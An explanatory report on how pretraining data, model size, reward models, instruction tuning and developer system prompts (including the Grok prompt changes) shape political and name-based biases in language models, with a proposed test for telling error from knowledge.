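Any stage of training could make a model harsher on Trump or kinder to Sweden. In pretraining, the model picks up associations with names. In supervised fine-tuning, the first part of instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns which of two replies is better. Once the model is in use, the developer can also steer it with a system prompt. To trace a difference to one stage, researchers need a copy of the model from each stage and the data used in that stage. The largest companies publish neither, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

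### Pretraining text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose models whose pretraining datasets do not overlap. From each dataset they took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents, leaving out code and mathematics. They then had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

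| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

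Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on American news articles the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance of the dataset is

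stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give +0.5. For the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions with 30 answers per version. The stances of data and model correlated at 0.88 on average.

The correlation between models' answers and their pretraining data is high, but each estimate rests on only eight policy areas, and five of the seven model-dataset pairs come from OLMo 3. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. More importantly, the pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers should match another model's data almost as well as its own. The match therefore does not show where the model got its opinions. Ceron and colleagues claim only an association.

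To show a cause, researchers have to change the data, as Waight and colleagues did when they trained copies of Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news. In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Feng and colleagues traced political bias from pretraining text into detectors of hate speech and misinformation, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

The policy areas also don't include any politicians, and a web page in favour of higher welfare spending may not praise anyone. OLMo 3's public data allows a more direct test. Researchers could have people rate the sentiment of passages about several hundred politicians with the names hidden, then check whether the base model gives the most negative labels to the politicians with the harshest coverage.

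*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' answers leaned toward Russia or Ukraine in different languages, and matched the languages to countries. Across the 35 countries with survey data, models' answers tended to be more pro-Russian in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably (r = 0.569). The published interval, 0.441 to 0.623, covers variation between topics and responses but not the uncertainty from having so few countries. If the 35 countries were independent, the interval would be roughly 0.29 to 0.76, but countries that share a language are not fully independent. Public opinion is also only a stand-in for training text, although the same people and newspapers help to produce both.

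Cao and colleagues linked GPT-4.1's optimism about Chinese firms to missing Chinese news. They found that the optimism was weaker for firms that also list their shares abroad, which fits their explanation because foreign journalists have more reason to cover such firms.

### Model size

Larger models may lean more strongly because they can store separate associations with each name, even weak ones, while a small model has to use the same parameters for many rarely mentioned politicians. Name-swapping results fit this explanation, as do preferences between news outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of equivalent news stories with different outlets' names attached and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models such as Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-Mini had stronger preferences between outlets than the smallest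 Llama and Qwen models did.

*Large Means Left* found a parallel pattern in 2025 for issues. Open models answered the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat for that year's German election with "yes", "neutral" or "no". With these coded as 0, 1 and 2, a model's agreement with a party is the average over all statements of

1 − ½ |party's answer − model's answer|

The researchers turned each model's agreement with five parties into an imaginary parliament and located its centre of gravity:

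θ = Σ (position × seats) / Σ seats

The parties' positions from left to right are −1 for the Left Party, −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the AfD. Suppose a model agrees with them, in that order, on 70%, 65%, 70%, 45% and 40% of the statements, and each party gets seats in proportion to that agreement. Then θ, the average position weighted by seats, is (−70 − 32.5 + 0 + 22.5 + 40) / 290, or −0.138, which is a lean of 13.8% to the left. The real averages were 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest.

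Some of this increase could come from the scoring. A model that always answers "neutral" agrees 50% with any party that always takes a side, and a model that answers at random does too, on average. Both would fill the imaginary parliament evenly and get a θ of zero, so a small model that barely understands the statements looks like a centrist. Debevc and colleagues, who tested eight Gemma and Qwen models with 300 versions of the test conditions, give the same warning about the Political Compass. Random answers also end up in the centre of that test, so the smallest models' moderate scores may only mean that they responded weakly to the content.

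The Llama 3 models leaned about 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size, so something in the newer data or training must have mattered in addition to size.

### Reward models and truthfulness

Many developers use a reward model for preference training, which learns from past choices between replies to score the preferred kind higher. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, so a bias in the reward model can pass into the chatbot.

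Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary preference data. They used 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in length and style. All three models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

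Such preference data mixes many goals, including politeness and harmlessness. The researchers therefore trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They started from Pythia base models of three sizes and used four datasets, which included school-level science questions and facts from Wikipedia. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements, usually more strongly in larger models. This is better evidence about the effect of size than the name-swapping audits, because all the Pythia sizes had the same pretraining text.

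Political content in the four datasets is an unlikely cause. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a stylistic feature, such as more negations. A simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words would detect such a feature, but it reproduced the political lean on only one dataset, which language models had written.

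The lean also varied by topic. In the regression for the truth-trained models, right-leaning statements about labour unions scored 0.232 points lower than left-leaning ones, but those about taxation scored 0.031 points higher and those about the death penalty 0.151 higher. A general preference for the left would not produce this mixture. Accurate, scientific writing in the pretraining text may appear more often alongside left-leaning positions on some subjects, so that rewarding such writing also rewards those positions. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have written more factual-sounding statements for the left on those subjects. Human-written pairs would help decide between these explanations. Neither the data nor the test was about individual politicians, so the experiment cannot show that a reward model would score praise of Biden above identical praise of Trump.

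### Does instruction tuning add a lean?

Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models disagree, and they used different methods. Rozado analyzed free text about public figures and found a much milder left lean in base models. The largest name-swapping audit, which used labels, reported bigger biases in base models, though its figures are unreliable. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, which used opinion questions and found that base models started further right and moved left after tuning. Base models also follow instructions poorly, and if a model gives erratic answers, its average lean will be weak even if its associations are strong.

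OLMo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released the intermediate versions. Its policy stances leaned in the same direction at every stage, which suggests that tuning did not create them. But the fine-tuning data is the most lopsided in Ceron and colleagues' table, so it could have strengthened those stances.

The best evidence on names comes from brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and finally to pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For example, models most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and named Chrome but picked Firefox. Parikh then followed three open models through their training and measured how often each preferred the picked brand to the named one.

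| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference training (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

The association already existed in the base models. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Fine-tuning on example replies changed little, but preference training then moved all three models toward the recommended brands.

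The preference data contained almost no examples that could have taught this directly. Parikh searched the requests for advice among OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs of replies and found the brand the model picked in three preferred replies and one rejected reply. The same shift occurred with choices other than brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model and 67% after preference training. The training seems to have rewarded some general quality of a good recommendation, which the model already associated with Brooks and pesto.

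Parikh suspects that the models that rate replies for preference training are the source of the differences. GPT-4o rated the replies for Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). However, Parikh had to compare Tulu with a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the replies. All three open models also come from one laboratory and have similar training recipes. When OLMo 3 7B answered freely, its picks changed during reinforcement learning, which comes after preference training.

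If politicians' names behave like brands, rewarding a calm and inclusive tone could raise a model's sentiment toward politicians it associates with that tone, even if the preference data named no politicians. Searching the data for names would then not reveal the cause. Researchers could test this with Parikh's method by replacing the brands with politicians and running name-swap sentences through the same intermediate model versions.

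Later training can also rearrange preferences that two models inherit from the same base. Khan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek model had markedly different preferences between sources, although they share a Llama base model. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they conclude in their 2026 audit that instruction tuning limits how a model expresses its associations without changing them. Among the audit's limitations, they accept that the people who compare replies, the company's guidelines and the design of the reward model could all add biases.

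### Instructions from the developer

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking for approval, and that Musk, who owns the company, was not involved. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

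This is a rare case in which the cause of favourable treatment is certain, because the instruction was in plain text and the company admitted it. It is less clear who wanted it. Euronews asked xAI to support Babuschkin's account but had received no reply when it published *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025). The instruction did not fully protect Musk. In an archived conversation from before its removal, Grok still called him "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. After the removal, it answered "Elon Musk".

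Later changes to the prompt had a broader aim. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and by 6 July 2025 xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers. According to Fortune (2025), users soon reported a shift to the right, including an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A few lines of instruction can evidently change a model's answers considerably without overriding everything it learned in training.

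Anyone with access to the underlying model can measure a prompt's effect by running the same questions with and without it. Changes made in training are much harder to trace. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July and found that Grok's answers about abortion had changed significantly. The direction of the change matched Musk's public statements, but an outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended it, and Grok 3 is no longer available for testing. Matches of this kind are also the main evidence for the wider claim that models reflect their creators.

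### Is a lower score an error or knowledge?

Knowing which stage of training produced a lean does not show whether the lean is justified. Pretraining text contains both accurate reporting and slander, and a developer may intervene to correct a false association or to protect the company's owner.

The differences may reflect knowledge, because names carry real information. A reader who ignored the North Korean government's record would often misjudge its announcements. *Anonymization and Information Loss* supports this for companies, using sentiment scores for news headlines to explain share-price reactions. With both sets of scores in the same regression, those from the original headlines had a coefficient of 0.315 and those from anonymised headlines had one of 0.135. The names and other identifying details therefore helped to explain how investors reacted. This does not prove that the extra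 information was accurate, because investors can also be prejudiced.

The case for error is strongest when the text leaves nothing for the record to add. A simple calculation shows why. Bayes' rule combines a country's record with new evidence:

odds after reading = odds from the record × strength of the evidence

Suppose one government keeps 80% of its funding promises (odds of 4 to 1) and another keeps 40% (2 to 3). Each announces, in identical sentences, that it has set money aside for a new promise. If such announcements are three times as common before kept promises as before broken ones, the odds that the new promise will be kept rise to 12 to 1 (92%) for the first government and 2 to 1 (67%) for the second. A careful reader should therefore give the two governments different scores.

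If the sentence reports that the government has already failed to pay, the odds that it kept its promise are zero, whatever its record. Both governments should therefore get the same score. A model that still rates one as more credible has made an error, even if its opinion of their records is accurate. The loss of accuracy for North Korea in the name-swapping audit is evidence of error only to the extent that the sentences were this decisive.

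Many tasks fall between these extremes. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score the same economic and security policies with endorsements from different powers. GPT-5's average score was 80.5 with American backing, 78.6 with European, 66.6 with Chinese and 63.2 with Russian. Claude Sonnet's was 72.0 with either Western endorser, 54.5 with China and 56.9 with Russia. Russia's support for a security policy is a clue about who expects to gain from it, but adds no information about what the policy contains. Scoring a policy lower for Russian or Chinese backing is therefore defensible if the user wants to predict its consequences, but much less so if the user wants an assessment of its wording. DeepSeek did not show the same pattern, and the experiment has no outcome that would show which model gives endorsements the right weight.

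When a task leaves less room for judgement, the differences can be slight. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) measured whether models' neutral headlines about failed resolutions were closer to supportive or opposing versions. Averages for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were within about 0.04 of zero. All four models leaned slightly against Russia and toward France.

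Knowledge also cannot explain why a score changes when the facts do not. DeepSeek rated Xi differently in different languages, and Grok's answers changed within days of a new prompt. In each case, at least one of the answers must summarize the evidence poorly, but the change does not show which one. Some differences, such as GPT-4.1's optimism about Chinese companies, come from missing information rather than from prejudice or knowledge.

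### A test that would separate the two

To separate error from knowledge in how models respond to a name, researchers could use cases whose outcomes they can check, such as whether governments paid what they promised or companies repaid their loans. The outcomes would have to date from after the models' training, so that they are not in the training data. Each case would need two texts, one from before the outcome was known and one that states it. Researchers would give the model each text with and without the government's or company's name and ask it to estimate the probability that the government or company paid.

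Nakagawa and colleagues define company bias as the score with the name minus the score without it. That difference would be the starting point, but its meaning depends on the text:

| Effect of adding the name | Text states the outcome | Text leaves the outcome open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, properly used | No change | More accurate forecasts |
| Error | Scores change | Forecasts change but are no more accurate, or less |

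Replacing the names in a text does not always hide its subject. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", and found that other details, such as a product, could also reveal the company. The program used found something to replace in only 78% of the headlines collected from the web. Studies that anonymise texts should therefore have people try to guess the identity in each one, and discard the texts in which they succeed.

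The accuracy of the forecasts matters because a model can be right about who is more reliable and still rely too much on the name. In the earlier example, the two governments keep 80% and 40% of their promises. A model that doesn't know the names and forecasts 60% for both has an average squared error of 0.24, where lower is better. If it knows the names and forecasts 80% and 40%, the error falls to 0.20. But if it exaggerates the difference and forecasts 95% and 10%, the error is about 0.26, which is worse than without the names even though it ranks the governments correctly.

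If the test showed such exaggeration, telling the model to ignore the name might not help, because Khan and colleagues found that prompts asking models to disregard sources were largely ineffective. Removing the name from the text would be safer.

The test would work for credibility, credit risk and other questions whose answers can eventually be checked against events. It would be less reliable for regulatory violations, because the official record depends on which companies regulators choose to investigate. It cannot establish how warmly a model should describe Trump or Ardern, since no later event shows what level of approval was right.
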